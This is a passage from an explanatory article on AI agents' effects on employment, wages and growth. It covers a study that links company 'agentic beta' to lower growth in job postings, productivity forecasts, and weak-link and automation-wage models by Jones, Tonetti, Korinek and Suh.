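1. They measured weekly growth in agents' use on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 models. They counted text from responses that ended with the model calling a software tool.
2. For each listed company, they estimated how its share price moved with that growth over 26 weeks, after allowing for movements in the whole market. They call the result its "agentic beta".
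3. They compared later growth in job postings at 1,784 companies with different betas, allowing for industry, size and finances.

A beta one standard deviation higher was associated with 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.20% lower growth over nine. In the six months after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025, growth in postings was 4.73% lower for each standard deviation of a company's beta just before the release. There was no significant relationship before the release. The decline was concentrated in non-senior jobs, and advertised wages did not fall.

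The before-and-after comparison makes this stronger evidence than a simple correlation, but it is valid only if companies with high and low betas would have followed similar paths had Anthropic never released the product. A beta also reflects what investors believe, and 26 weekly observations is a small sample. As a check, Borri and colleagues searched company filings and found that companies with a beta one standard deviation higher were 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents, compared with an average of 5.5%.

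The timing does not fit well with the idea that agents were already replacing workers. Job postings at the more exposed companies were lower from October 2025, when agents' share of OpenRouter traffic had risen only from 8.5% to 10.3%. That share did not pass half until March 2026. Employers may have hired less because they expected agents to improve, or something else may have affected the same companies. The study compares companies with each other, so it cannot measure how many jobs the whole economy lost.

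### Why the figures can lag or run ahead

Employment can lag behind machines' abilities for years while firms reorganise their work. Before a hospital uses a machine to look for tumours, it may also need a regulator's approval and to know who is liable if the machine misses one.

Even a company that adopts AI quickly can run short of people to supervise it. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. As Epoch AI found with its own staff's tasks, work that still needs checking saves less labour than its score suggests.

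The figures can also exaggerate what AI can do. US employers cited AI in 116,175 announced job cuts in the first eight months of 2026, about 22% of the total, according to BusinessToday's *US jobs paradox*. An employer that wants to cut costs anyway may cite AI rather than admit that sales are weak. Others cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work later. Meta planned smaller teams with AI support, then scaled back parts of the plan after concerns about productivity, reliability, security and resistance from employees.

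Pay is also hard to interpret. An analysis by the recruitment site Indeed, reported by BusinessToday, found that advertised pay had risen 5.7% more in jobs exposed to AI than in other jobs since ChatGPT's release. The difference fell to 2.4% when the analysis compared each job title with its own past pay and allowed for seniority. Part of the apparent pay rise therefore came from employers advertising more senior jobs.

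Estimates of AI's effect on output depend on how much of each job it can speed up. Anthropic first calculated that wide adoption could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that allowing for Claude's failures reduced the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points. Allowing for essential tasks that AI could not speed up reduced it to between 0.6 and 0.8 points.

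### The weak-link argument

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies that last correction to the whole economy. It treats output as the product of many essential tasks, so the scarcest ones, or "weak links", hold output back however cheap other tasks become.

A computer chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that its share of income fell even as its use grew rapidly.

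Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share *s* of the economy:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, production needs every task in fixed proportions. With σ at 1/2, which is in line with estimates of how easily machines replace labour, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%, because software makes up about 2% of the economy. Unlimited free cognitive work of all kinds would raise output by 50%, assuming such work makes up a third of the economy.

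Those figures assume that people whose tasks are automated don't move to other work. If a product requires ten tasks in equal amounts, with one worker doing each, and machines take over nine of them, all ten workers can do the remaining task. Output then rises tenfold, but better machines can't raise it any further.

The tenfold limit holds only for fixed proportions. With σ at 1/2, the economy can substitute more of the nine automated tasks for some of the tenth, and the limit is a hundredfold. The table gives the limits for an economy where people do every task at first, then unlimited machines take over some tasks and the workers move to the rest.

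| Tasks machines can do | Highest output, fixed proportions | Highest output, σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | no limit from labour | no limit from labour |

Automating the first 90% of tasks multiplies the limit on output by the same factor as automating the next 9%. Jones (2026) therefore argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

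The model's dates are much less certain than its logic. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti's baseline put output in 2040 4% above a path of constant growth. By March they had replaced that projection with two scenarios. If AI continues past patterns of automation, growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. They estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT what share of tasks machines did in each period, a method they call a "heroic measurement".

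Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even the fastest weak-link scenario is too slow. It cites a version in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, but predicts at least 30% because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner. The weak-link argument does not rule this out, since weak links limit output only while some essential tasks still need people.

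### Wages before and after full automation

The same scarcity can raise wages. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do tasks that need more computing, and people concentrate on the tasks that remain. Machines then produce plenty of everything else, which makes human work more valuable. But automation also leaves fewer tasks that need people, and eventually this can lower wages by more than scarcity raises them.

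A small example using their equations shows both effects. Suppose the economy has nine machines for every worker, a machine is as productive as a worker at any task it can do, and σ is 1/2. Output and wages both start at 1.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 75% | 8 | 4 |
| 80% | 9 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 100% | 10 | 1 |

When 90% of tasks are automated, the remaining tenth still need people, but workers also make up a tenth of the combined workforce of people and machines. Workers are no longer scarce, so a worker earns no more than a machine, and wages collapse before automation is complete.

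Building more machines postpones the fall in wages. With unlimited machines, the wage in this example would rise to 100 when 90% of tasks were automated and 10,000 at 99%, then drop to 1 at full automation. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as depending on a race between automation and investment. Wages can rise forever if there is no limit to the complexity of human tasks and enough very hard ones remain. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse however much people save.

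In simulations of full automation within five or 20 years, output grows up to ten times as fast as usual while wages collapse. Mechanize's founders expect a similar collapse but think income from investments and transfers would more than replace wages. In another simulation, a burst of automation lowers wages, but wages recover once investment catches up, because some hard tasks have not been automated. A fall in wages therefore wouldn't prove that full automation was near. Society could also keep wages up by reserving enough jobs, such as those of judges and priests, for people.

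These models show how statistics could change smoothly for years before a sudden break. In January Jones and Tonetti simulated three futures: people always keep some tasks, their share of tasks shrinks towards zero, or machines take over every task. Growth ends up slow in the first and explosive in the third, but output per person was very similar in all three for 75 years. Their March revision shortens that period in the fastest case, but growth still explodes only when the last weak links disappear.

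In *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, Korinek and others have since modelled the US economy of 2030 for Anthropic. In their scenarios, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the normal rate of growth. Knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer only when growth is faster than any in economic history. Unemployment figures could therefore look normal even if AI has already become very capable.

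### New tasks

People also keep finding new things to do, so the share of work that machines can do may fall even as the machines improve. If machines can do 60 of 100 tasks and people take up 20 new ones that machines cannot do, the share drops from 60% to 50%. The International Monetary Fund study identified 51 new AI-related skills in job postings, including prompt engineering (writing and refining instructions for AI models). Employees at Anthropic have begun building tools to monitor their agents. An exposure score based on an old list of tasks would leave out such work.

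Economists disagree about how to count automation. Jones and Tonetti keep the number of tasks fixed and treat most inventions as new ways of doing existing tasks, such as a tractor replacing an ox and plough. They point out that if every task is essential, adding more tasks could reduce output by creating new weak links.

Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only recombine basic mental tasks that people have always done. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what result she wants, writes an instruction, reads the answer and judges whether to try again. People could do all of these things long before language models existed. On this view, new occupations protect workers only while they include a basic task that machines cannot do. Once machines can do every basic task, they could take over a new occupation as soon as it appeared.
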